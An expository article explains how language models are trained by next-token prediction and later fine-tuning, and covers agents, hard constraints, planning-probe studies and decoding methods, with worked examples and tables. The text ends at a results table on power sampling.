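# Next-token training, long-horizon goals and hard constraints in language-model decision making

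## How a language model is trained and how it comes to make decisions

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of it. Developers train such networks on enormous collections of writing, much of it from the web. They then use the trained model for a different task, choosing a series of actions towards a goal that may be many steps away. The goal often comes with fixed rules. For example, a travel assistant might have to get someone to Lisbon by Friday, on a budget of 900 euros, without deleting any files on the traveller's computer.

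When a model fails at work like this, the cause may be the quantity that training optimises, the optimisation procedure, the method for choosing outputs from the trained model, or the limits of the network's memory and architecture. These causes need different remedies, and telling them apart requires some terminology.

### Predicting the next token

The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. English tokens are mostly whole words, while words in other languages are split more often. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Given their standard example phrase, "So long and thanks for", a model with a toy vocabulary of four words might give "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real vocabulary often has more than 50,000 tokens,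 and the model gives each one a probability at every step.

Next-token prediction means training the model to give high probability to the token that comes next in an existing text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. At each position it is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the loss for a whole text is the sum of these terms. (Jurafsky and Martin divide the sum by the number of tokens, which makes no difference to the argument.) For the three-token sentence "Keep the file", with invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the sum is as follows.

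| Correct token | Probability, given the tokens before it | −log p |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| file | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| Whole sentence | 0.04 | 3.219 |

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Doubling the probability of either "Keep" or "the" lowers the total loss by 0.693, even though only "Keep" determines what happens to the file.

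The 0.04 in the bottom row comes from the chain rule of probability, which writes the probability of a sequence as a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

In this example, the product is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.04, and −log 0.04 is 3.219, which equals the sum of the token losses. Lowering that sum is therefore the same as raising the probability of the whole text. The chain rule holds for any distribution over sequences. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this the most tempting defence of the method, because it means that a sufficiently expressive network that produces one token at a time can, in principle, represent any way of writing or solving problems.

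### Correct text in training, the model's own text in use

During training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens rather than from its own guesses, a method called teacher forcing. Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a parlour game devised by the mathematician Claude Shannon, in which a player guesses the next word of a hidden passage, hears the right answer, and continues from there. Suppose that in the example above the model gave "Delete" a probability of 0.60 as the first word. The training program records a loss of 2.303 for the 0.10 on the correct word, "Keep", and the model then predicts the second word with "Keep" as the first word, even though it favoured "Delete".

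When the model is in use, a program picks one token from the model's distribution, appends it to the text so far, and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a token that marks the end. This is called autoregressive generation. Unlike in training, there is no correct text to replace the model's output, so if the first word is "Delete", it stays, and the model predicts every later token from text that includes it.

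The program also needs a rule for choosing the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Lowering a setting called temperature brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the top candidate's probability from about 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises the probability to 0.95. With "Delete" at 0.60 and "Keep" at 0.10, greedy decoding would write "Delete" every time, and plain sampling would write "Keep" in about one run out of ten. The network is the same in both cases, so a bad output does not by itself show that the model learned the wrong thing.

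Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that critics of next-token prediction often conflate teacher forcing with autoregressive generation, although the two fail in different ways.

### Later stages of training

Training on general text, or pretraining, produces a model that continues documents but does not reliably do what someone asks. Jurafsky and Martin reprint an example in which an early GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a plausible continuation, since a list of exercises might contain similar requests in a row.

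Developers therefore next train the model to imitate good answers, a step usually called instruction tuning. They collect instructions paired with suitable responses and train the model on them with the same next-token loss, computed only over the response tokens.

Next, the model learns from human preferences. People, or sometimes another model, compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more probable. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network learns to predict the human choices and then gives new responses a score, called the reward. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early recipe, OpenAI's InstructGPT, used about 10,000 examples to imitate, 33,000 prompts for training the scoring network, and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Lambert also points out that this differs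 greatly from a long task. The score applies to the whole response, and the response usually doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so the usual set-up involves only one decision.

Outcome training is reinforcement learning in which the model makes complete attempts and the reward depends on the result, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Some requirements on form are just as easy to check. Jurafsky and Martin's examples include an essay of more than 30 sentences, certain keywords and output in a given data format. Developers use outcome training mainly for reasoning models, which write out intermediate thinking before they answer or act. By 2026 leading models go through many rounds of these later stages, according to Lambert, and the share of computation that goes into reinforcement learning has grown fast. Few models in practical use are therefore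 trained only on next-token prediction, though all the later training starts from a network that was.

### From text to actions

An agent here is a language model whose output can trigger other programs. The model receives an observation as text and writes more text, part of which is a command in an agreed format. A surrounding program carries out the command and appends the result to the text as a new observation, and the loop repeats.

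Jurafsky and Martin show a short run from ReAct, an early design of this kind. The question is which device, apart from the Apple Remote, can control the program that the Apple Remote was made for. The model writes that it should look up the Apple Remote, then searches for it. The result mentions a media program called Front Row. A search for "Front Row" finds no page with that name but returns a list of similar titles, including "Front Row (software)". The model searches for that title, finds that keyboard function keys can also control the program, and gives them as the answer. The model generated each of these four actions, the three searches and the answer, as a string of tokens, in the same way as any other text.

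*Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian, 2026) describes such a run in terms from the theory of sequential decisions, in a form that suits language models. At each step t, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action aₜ and collects a reward rₜ. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, where the situation may include the entire history of the run. A language model in an agent loop is already a policy, because it gives a probability for every command it could write. By the chain rule, that probability is the product of the probabilities of the command's tokens, each given all the text before it.

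The horizon is the number of steps over which a decision's consequences must be considered. Its length depends on what counts as a step. A run of 40 commands has a horizon of 40 if each command is a step. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) treats each token as an action, and by that count the same run can easily have a horizon of many thousands.

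The return is the total reward over a whole run, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T for a run of T steps. Many authors multiply later rewards by a discount factor, a number no greater than 1, so that early rewards weigh more. The value of a situation is the return expected from that point on under a given policy. If the travel assistant earns a reward of 1 for a successful trip and nothing otherwise, the value of having just booked a particular flight is the chance that the trip still works out. That chance might be 0.7 with one policy and 0.2 with another that handles hotels badly.

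### Hard constraints

A hard constraint is a condition that invalidates the whole plan if the agent breaks it once, whereas a preference can be traded off against other preferences. A traveler may accept a longer walk in exchange for a cheaper hotel, but if the meeting is on Friday, a plan that reaches Lisbon on Saturday fails no matter how much money it saves.

Much of the technical literature uses "constraint" for something weaker than a hard constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways of writing a safety condition into a decision problem. One of the most popular formulations limits only the expected total cost. If the budget is 900 euros, a policy that spends 600 euros in half of its runs and 1,100 in the other half satisfies this limit, because its expected cost is 850, even though it overspends half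 the time. A hard constraint requires the limit to hold with probability 1, as three of the seven formulations do.

The travel assistant's three rules differ in where a breach can occur. "Never delete a file" applies to every step, and one command is enough to break it. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives a medical example, a cap on each dose of a drug. It describes such limits as significantly harder to handle than limits on long-run cost, because the policy has to stay inside the safe region at every step, regardless of random events. A designer can encode such a limit by making any breach lead to a heavily penalized failure state that the process can never leave.

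The budget limits total spending rather than any particular purchase. A 400-euro hotel is within budget after a 450-euro flight but not after a 550-euro one, so the agent has to keep track of what it has already spent as well as consider the current purchase.

"Arrive by Friday" constrains the final state. Nothing that happens on Tuesday breaks it, though a booking made on Tuesday can make it impossible to keep. The same mathematics still covers it, because Wachi and colleagues include a formulation in which the permitted cost changes over time. The Friday rule is equivalent to assigning a cost of 1 to every moment when the traveller is not in Lisbon, and permitting a cost of 1 before the deadline and 0 at the deadline.

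### What the loss leaves out

Pretraining lowers the sum of −log p over existing texts. Someone who relies on an agent wants a high expected return over the runs that the agent's actions produce, with certain harms kept within set limits with probability 1. Neither the rewards nor the harms appear in the training loss. If the training documents continue a passage with "Delete the file" more often than with "Keep the file", the model with the lowest loss gives "Delete" the higher probability, whether or not the deletion did any harm. The lecture notes *RLHF and Alignment* describe pretraining as behaviour cloning, the imitation of recorded behaviour "without any notion of task performance".

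That fact about the formula does not show that a trained model ignores goals or rules. The people who wrote the training text had goals and often followed rules, and a model that keeps track of both will predict their next words better. For example, a model that has followed the dates in an itinerary can more easily predict its last line. Srivastava and Aggarwal write that training on examples can teach coherence, factual reliability or safety but does not optimise them directly, so much depends on how well the examples represent them.

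An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this. They used optimal policies to solve synthetic decision problems, wrote the runs out as text, and further trained a pretrained model on that text with the standard next-token loss. On long-horizon problems, this roughly halved the gap between the model's return and the best possible return. The loss had no reward term, so the information about which actions lead to high returns came from the examples. The researchers could supply that information only because they could compute the optimal actions beforehand.

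## In what sense next-token training is short-sighted

People often call next-token prediction myopic because each term of the pretraining loss scores a single token. The word has three meanings in this debate, and pretraining is myopic in only one of them, though that one matters a great deal for an agent whose actions have effects.

### Three meanings of "myopic"

A network is cognitively myopic if it computes nothing about the future when it makes a prediction. Pretraining does not push a network towards this, because the next token often depends on what the writer expected to happen later. For example, strong chess players choose each move by considering replies that the opponent might make several moves later. A network that works out some of those replies will better predict the next move in a record of the game.

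Prediction myopia means that training tunes the computation at each position only to predict the next token. Pretraining is not myopic in this sense, at least in transformers, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. The loss adds up errors over the whole text, and later positions can read what the network computed at earlier ones, so training can also tune the computation at one position to help predict later tokens.

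Consequence-blindness means that training takes no account of what the model's outputs would lead to. Here pretraining really is short-sighted. The training text already exists, so no prediction can change what follows. Suppose half of the training documents continue a passage with "Keep" and half with "Delete". The text after "Keep" is easy to predict and adds a further loss of 0.2, while the text after "Delete" is hard and adds 3.0. If the model gives "Keep" the probability q and "Delete" the rest, its expected loss is

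½(−log q) + ½(−log(1 − q)) + ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 3.0

Only the first two terms contain q. Their sum is lowest at q = 0.5, where it is 0.693, and rises to 1.204 at q = 0.9. The other two terms total 1.6 for any q, because teacher forcing supplies the real word each time. If the model had to continue from its own samples, and the loss following each possible word stayed the same, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 would cut that 1.6 to 0.48. This reduction is never possible in pretraining, so pretraining creates no pressure to steer a text towards easy continuations or good outcomes.

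A consequence-blind model can still write goal-directed text by imitation, and its next-token probabilities can contain information about how a text will turn out. The blindness also depends on the training text being independent of the model. This becomes less true as more of the web consists of model output, because the correct prediction then depends partly on how models like this one behave. The trained network also does not necessarily share the properties of its training objective, since it might generalise in ways that the loss never rewarded. Outcome training deliberately ends the blindness by making the reward depend on tokens that the model chose.

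Pretraining rewards accuracy over the whole text, but a model gives up accuracy on the next word to predict later words better only when its capacity is limited. Suppose a network reads one word and condenses it into an internal summary. One component predicts the second word from the summary, and another predicts the third word from the summary and the true second word. If the summary has room for everything both components need, there is no trade-off. If it is too small, training has to divide the space, and when the second word is nearly certain anyway, most of the space will go to information about the third. Even then, deliberately guessing the second word wrong would not improve the prediction of the third, because the component that predicts the third word receives the true second word.

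### How a later loss reaches earlier computation

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every position in the text has a hidden state, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Through an operation called attention, the hidden state at each position can depend on those at earlier positions but not later ones. A position's hidden state after the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token.

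Training adjusts the network's weights by means of the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate the paths that the gradient can take by pretending that each position i has its own copy θᵢ of the weights. In practice all the copies are the same θ, and the gradient of the total loss is then

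∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σ_{j≥i} ∇_{θᵢ} ℓⱼ

where ℓⱼ is the loss at position j. The terms with j = i concern the prediction that the network makes at position i itself. The terms with j > i measure how the computation at position i affects a later loss, by way of the hidden states that attention reads. A text of 64 positions has 64 terms of the first kind and 2,016 of the second, although the count says nothing about their size.

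Suppose an itinerary gives the arrival day in its first sentence and repeats it in its last. If the model predicts the repeated day badly, part of the gradient changes the computation at the first mention so that the hidden state there encodes the day in a form later positions can use. The gradient does not reflect what would have followed if the first sentence had named a different day. During pretraining, gradients flow through hidden states but not through the model's choice of words, so pretraining can train a network to prepare for later predictions without training it to account for the consequences of its output.

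### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

These gradient terms may have little effect. Wu and colleagues compared two explanations for why hidden states contain information that later positions use. Under pre-caching, the network computes something at one position because it will help at later ones, even though it is useless for predicting the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later tokens, so the network provides useful information to later positions without any training pressure to do so.

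To tell the two apart, they trained models with the j > i terms removed, which they call myopic training. A myopically trained network can still use its earlier hidden states, but training never shapes those states for later use. The myopia gap is the resulting extra loss.

They first built a task in which preparing in advance should help. At each position n, the network receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The correct output is xₙ when the switch is 0 and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers when it is 1. A small network has difficulty computing ten sines at once, but it can easily compute one at each position, before it is needed, and add them up later. The table gives the errors of two-layer transformers, measured by Huber loss (similar to squared error, but penalizes large mistakes less) and divided by p.

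| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

A model that always answers zero scores 1.26, so myopic training achieved almost nothing. At p = 0.01, there is about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine, but ordinary training still taught the network to compute it.

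The effect was much smaller in natural language. The researchers trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. Ordinary training reached a loss of 3.28 per token and myopic training 3.40. This difference of 0.12 means the ordinary model gave the correct token about 13% more probability, as a geometric average. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so most of the benefit of context remained without pre-caching. The myopic model was better at the start of a sequence, where it could devote all its computation to the next token, but worse later on.

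Another experiment tested how much preparing for later tokens worsens prediction of the next one. Its model only had to predict the next token, while a frozen copy of the ordinary model supplied the earlier hidden states. The loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. At this size, then, the ordinary model gives up only a tiny amount of accuracy on the next token to improve its later predictions.

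Wu and colleagues continued training models from the open Pythia family, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the larger models lost more from myopic training. These models started from ordinary pretrained checkpoints, so some of the gap may come from unlearning preparation for later tokens. The sequences were again only 64 tokens long. The results suggest that the gap grows with scale, but they can't be used to estimate its size in the models of 2026 because the models tested were small and from an earlier generation.

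Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe another way such features can arise, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that training develops for use at one position also appears at others, where it may have no immediate use. Circuit sharing needs no gradient from a later token to an earlier hidden state.

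They then tested cases where sharing weights is not enough. In one task, the first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of whichever tokens most often followed the letter A in the first half. To solve it, a network must mark each token that comes right after an A in the first half, even though the mark cannot help it predict the next random token. Myopically trained networks never learned the task, with or without shared weights.

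Rofin and colleagues found that pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed to how a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello came to represent squares that had no bearing on the next legal move. They retraced the training run and measured how strongly each part of the gradient pushed the network towards its final representation. For these squares, the 95% interval for the direct contribution from the immediate prediction included zero (−4.69 to 2.74). Pre-caching contributed between 0.55 and 3.05, and circuit sharing between 2.93 and 9.91. Finding information about the future in a hidden state therefore does not establish that training put it there because it would be useful later.

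### How far ahead hidden states carry information

Researchers usually look for such information with a probe, a small predictor trained to identify a property of the text from a model's hidden states. If a probe can predict the final answer from the hidden state at the first word of a solution, that state contains something correlated with the answer.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, probed two reasoning models on 12 tasks. The models were Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained on those tasks with reinforcement learning. They tried to predict the final answer, the total length of the reasoning and each of the next eight tokens from the hidden states along each written chain of reasoning.

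In one task, Parity, the model must determine whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The prompt contains the whole list, so the answer is fixed before the model writes anything. Yet the probe stayed at chance for almost all of the solution. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's probability for the right answer was 0.51 after the model had counted the second-to-last digit and 0.97 after the last. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 0.51 and 0.94.

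Parity is a classic hard case for transformers, and these models answered at about chance when they had to reply without written reasoning. A network that cannot compute the answer in a few layers cannot store it early, however it was trained, so it would be a mistake to blame the training objective when the answer is not stored early. In this task, the models compute in written reasoning what their hidden states cannot compute in advance, so a short horizon inside the network is compatible with a correct solution many steps long.

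On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the probe did find early signs of the answer. Its predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning, which fits a rough initial guess better than a worked-out plan. The probe's top five guesses for upcoming tokens included the correct one more than half the time only for the next two tokens. It could predict further ahead in tasks such as Parity, where the reasoning follows a repetitive pattern.

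A probe's accurate predictions don't necessarily show that a model has planned ahead. Xu and colleagues could predict the length of a Parity solution well from its first hidden states, but a solution's length is roughly proportional to the length of the list in the prompt, so the list's length was enough to predict it. The predictions were poor in a task about finding routes through a graph, where the input's length gives no such hint.

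A probe may also solve part of the problem itself, so that its accuracy reflects its own training as well as the model's hidden states. To avoid this, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

It is zero when A and B are independent. Hidden states are too large to count directly, so a separate network compressed them into a limited set of codes. A was the code for everything the model had computed while reading the prompt, and B was the code for its last hidden state before it wrote a later token.

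The models were small, with the architecture of the smallest GPT-3. The horizon depended heavily on the task. For sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. When the model had to find a path through a graph from a start to a goal, the mutual information stayed high along the path. On short paths it was higher for the second intermediate node than for the first, as one would expect if the model worked backwards from the goal. Models trained to predict several tokens at once did not differ consistently from models trained to predict only the next token.

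The path-finding graphs also contained a decoy and a second correct path that the model did not output. On short paths, the ordinary model's computation had 7.6 times as much mutual information with the unused correct path as with the decoy. On long paths the ratio was 1.45, and the share of correct answers fell from 92% to 60%. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare mutual information values only within one setting, because the absolute values depend on the compression. Like a probe result, mutual information also does not show that the model uses its early computation to make the later choice. The two can be correlated simply because the prompt influences both.

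### Whether a model uses what a probe can read

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict its future tokens, but counting in twos requires no plan. Hanna and Ameisen propose that planning requires an internal representation of a later word that causes the model both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context into which the word fits (backward planning). Testing either condition requires changing the representation and observing the effect on the output.

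*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, in which the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The researchers found internal features for "rabbit" active before the model began the second line. They had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed these features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which did not rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting a planned word made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

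The intervention changed both the ending and the words leading up to it, so it meets both conditions. But the finding covers only some poems in one model. The researchers identified planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, possibly because their tools missed them in the rest. According to Anthropic, the method captures a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, and analysing a few dozen words takes hours of human work.

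Open models do less of this kind of planning. Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest test, the model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to write "an" rather than "a" for "accountant" to come next. The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Switching off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold made it more likely, so the planned noun influenced the choice of article one word earlier.

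The results on couplets were weaker. Without intervention, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models switch to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme didn't lead up to it any better than the original words did. In Hanna and Ameisen's terms, these models showed forward planning but almost no backward planning.

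Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, applied a probe and an intervention to the same couplets, in models from three open families with up to 70 billion parameters. In ordinary text, the probes' accuracy fell to that of guessing from word frequencies by the eighth token ahead. In couplets, the rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes could detect information about it at the break, and this signal was stronger in larger models in all three families. From the probes alone, all the large models seemed to plan their rhymes at the line break.

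The intervention produced a different result. Ma and Rui replaced hidden states in one run with those from a run whose first line ended in another word, and counted how often the second line then rhymed with that word. They did this separately at the last word of the first line and at the line break. The table gives the results for the largest model in each family when they replaced the states in all layers at once.

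| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. In that model, the effect depended largely on five attention heads that copy rhyme information forward from the last word. The percentages are rough because they come from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, but the contrast is far too large to be noise. A second method, which adds an average difference between rhymes to the hidden states, gave the same pattern. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) had used a similar technique and also found that most open models of up to about 30 billion parameters rely on the last word itself.

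In the Qwen and Llama models that Ma and Rui studied, the rhyme information at the line break is probably a by-product of attention to the preceding word. These models still rhyme, but they do so by attending to that word again while generating the second line.

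## What a perfect next-token predictor would still not guarantee

Suppose that, after any possible text, a model gave each next token exactly the probability it has in the distribution the training text came from. Real models fall short of this, and their errors build up over a long run. But any failure that remained in the perfect model would not be caused by poor prediction, so neither more data of the same kind nor a larger network would fix it.

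### How exact probabilities take account of the future

The best defence of next-token prediction is that exact next-token probabilities already take account of every possible continuation. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, make this precise by comparing language models with energy-based models, which score whole texts. If R(w) is the score of a complete text w, an energy-based model gives that text the probability

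p(w) = exp R(w) / Σ exp R(w′)

where the sum runs over all possible texts w′. Such a model looks at whole texts by construction, but nobody can compute the sum for realistic cases. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, texts of just 20 tokens already give about 10⁹⁴ terms.

To get from whole texts to next tokens, write the score of a text as a sum of token scores r(s, y), where s is the text so far and y is the next token. (Any score fits this form, because the last token can carry all of it.) The probability of y after s is the share of probability, among all texts that begin with s, that belongs to texts continuing with y. The tokens in s contribute the same factor to all of these texts, so it cancels. What remains for y is exp r(s, y) times a sum over everything that could follow. If V(s + y) is the logarithm of that sum, then y has the weight exp q(s, y), where

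q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s + y)

Dividing this weight by the total for all candidate tokens gives the next-token probability.

The first term, r(s, y), is the token's immediate score. The second, V(s + y), is the value of s + y, the text with y appended. It equals log Σ exp q(s + y, y′), summed over the tokens y′ that could come next. Each q in that sum contains a further V, and so on until the end-of-text token, whose q has no V term. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation adds only the value of the best later option to the immediate reward, whereas the soft version combines the values of all later options.

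For example, suppose only three texts are possible. Two begin with the token A and have probability 0.3 each, and the third begins with B and has probability 0.4. Let each text's whole score, log 0.3 or log 0.4, be assigned to its last token, so that r is zero for the first token. Then V(A) = log(0.3 + 0.3) = −0.51 and V(B) = log 0.4 = −0.92, which give A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. Since r is zero for the first token, both values come entirely from the endings.

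A program that started from R would have to work backwards through every continuation to find V. Training avoids this because 60% of the training texts begin with A, and the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. Blondel and colleagues prove that, for any distribution of examples, the lowest possible next-token loss equals the lowest possible loss of an energy-based model trained on whole texts, and that both models represent the same distribution at that minimum. They checked this with synthetic languages small enough for them to compute the full sum. The two kinds of model reached the same loss, and their loss curves were close throughout training.

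Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing can leave a model unable to plan. Blondel and colleagues reply that the minimum of the loss already includes lookahead, so a model that fails to plan must have failed to reach that minimum. However, their proof treats the model as a table with a separate entry for every context. A real transformer has to compute the immediate score and the value of all possible futures together, from the past text alone. Blondel and colleagues call this a "dual task" and leave open how much harder it is to learn. Their proof therefore shows that the objective itself doesn't prevent planning, but it doesn't show that training gets anywhere near the minimum.

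### Whose goal the value reflects

The equation holds for any score R, so the lookahead it describes favors whatever texts R scores highly. After perfect pretraining, we can take R(w) to be the log-probability of w in the training distribution. V(s) is then the log of the total probability of all texts that begin with s. A high V(s) means only that texts beginning with s are likely under the training distribution.

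Suppose that in both texts beginning with A, the booked trip reaches Lisbon on Saturday, and in the one beginning with B, it arrives on Friday. The perfect predictor still gives A a probability of 0.6, even though its prediction fully accounts for where A leads.

Developers can make the score reflect the Friday deadline by rewarding on-time arrival. Reinforcement learning on language models usually combines a reward with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and the best policy is again an energy-based model. In the form Blondel and colleagues use, each text has a probability proportional to p_ref(w) × exp R(w), where p_ref is the reference model's probability and R is now the reward. If the reward is 2 for arriving on Friday and 0 for arriving late, the weight of B rises from 0.4 to 0.4 × e² = 2.96, and its probability rises from 0.40 to 0.83. V now reflects the user's goal because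 someone supplied a reward that does. The late trips still have a probability of 0.17, so a large reward makes breaking a rule less likely but does not prevent it.

### Finding the best text

A perfect predictor also leaves open how to choose one text from the distribution. In the example with three texts, greedy decoding takes A, because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and produces a text with probability 0.3. The likeliest text begins with B and has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding misses it because V in the equation sums over all the endings, so a token can score well by having many less probable ones. Finding the likeliest text requires comparing the single most probable ending after each token.

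Whether the greedy choice is a mistake for the user depends on what the endings mean. If the two texts after A are two wordings of the same answer, the model gives that answer a probability of 60%, and starting with A is sensible. If they are two different routes and a traveller has to commit to one, the 60% is the combined probability of both routes, not the probability of either one.

Lowering the temperature does not solve the problem. Low-temperature sampling raises each next-token probability to a power α and rescales. An alternative, the power distribution, raises the probability of each whole text to that power. Karan and Du (2025) show in *Reasoning with Sampling* that these are different operations. To weight a first token, low temperature adds up the probabilities of all the texts that begin with it and then raises the sum to the power α, whereas the power distribution raises each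 text's probability to α before adding. With α = 4, the weights in the example are as follows.

| Method | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | (0.3 + 0.3)⁴ = 0.1296 | 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 | 16% |
| Power distribution | 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ = 0.0162 | 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 | 61% |

Low-temperature sampling produces the most likely text less often than ordinary sampling, which produces it with 40% probability. The power distribution gives that text a higher probability, but computing its next-token probabilities again requires a sum over all possible continuations.

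Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, study which decoding methods are consistent. A method is consistent for a given goal if its expected loss approaches the lowest possible value as the predictor approaches the true distribution. If the goal is to reproduce the distribution of human text, random sampling at temperature 1 is always consistent because, by the chain rule, drawing each token with its exact conditional probability draws the whole text with its exact probability. Sampling at any other temperature is not consistent for this goal unless the distribution is uniform or deterministic.

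Sampling is usually suboptimal when the goal is a correct answer. Trauger and Tewari measure error by counting the windows of N consecutive tokens in the output that differ from the true text. When N is 1, this is the number of wrong tokens. When N is the full length, only an exact match counts as correct, so the best output is the most likely text. A method is not optimal if it sometimes returns anything other than a best output, as sampling does except in special cases.

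No method that runs in polynomial time solves this second problem for every distribution. If the vocabulary has m tokens, texts have length L and looking up one next-token probability takes time C, Trauger and Tewari prove that an always-optimal method needs at least

C × (mᴸ − 1)

in the worst case. Their proof uses the uniform distribution, in which every next token always has probability 1/m. Picture all possible texts as a tree with mʲ branches at level j. The number mᴸ − 1 is exactly the fraction (m − 1)/m of all branches. A method that looks up fewer must therefore have looked up less than that fraction on at least one level, and on that level at least two branches from the same point are unseen. A single unseen branch would do no harm, since the probabilities at each point add up to 1. With two unseen, either could have a probability above 1/m and lead to a better text than any found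 so far, so the method cannot rule this out without another lookup.

In the uniform case, all texts are equally likely, so any output would be right. The work lies in checking that no other text is more likely. A real language model also returns all m next-token probabilities in one pass, which divides the count by m − 1 but leaves it exponential in the length. The bound applies to methods that must be right for every distribution and use no information about it except these probabilities. Natural language is far from uniform, so a search can often stop much earlier.

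Trauger and Tewari tested how often simple methods miss the best output by generating random Markov chains, in which the next token depends only on the current one. They generated 200 chains for each setting, with up to eight possible tokens and texts up to eight tokens long. They found the best text by brute force and compared it with the output of a method that examines the next K tokens, keeps the first token of the most likely combination, and repeats. (K = 1 is greedy decoding.) When the loss counted wrong tokens, the method missed the optimum about 10% of the time even for short texts and very uneven distributions. It did better at finding the most likely whole text. Random chains are not language, so these rates do not carry over to any particular model, but they show that such misses are not rare.

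Looking further ahead can even make the result worse, unless the method looks all the way to the end of the text. The following distribution over three-token texts uses rounded probabilities from one of their proofs.

| Text | Probability |
|---|---|
| 000 | 0.41 |
| 011 | 0.10 |
| 110 | 0.24 |
| 111 | 0.25 |

Greedy decoding starts with 0, which has a total probability of 0.51, and reaches the most likely text, 000. A method that looks two tokens ahead compares 0.41 for "00" with 0.49 for "11", so it starts with 1 and ends at 111, which has a probability of only 0.25. Beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial texts at each step, can fail for the same reason if it discards the beginning of the best text.

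Approximate methods can still help a lot in practice. Karan and Du approximate the power distribution by repeatedly picking a random point in the text, rewriting everything after it, and accepting or rejecting the rewrite according to the probabilities of the whole text before and after the change. They tested this on models without outcome training. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics (MATH500), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The last row shows the same model after outcome training on mathematics problems.

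| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
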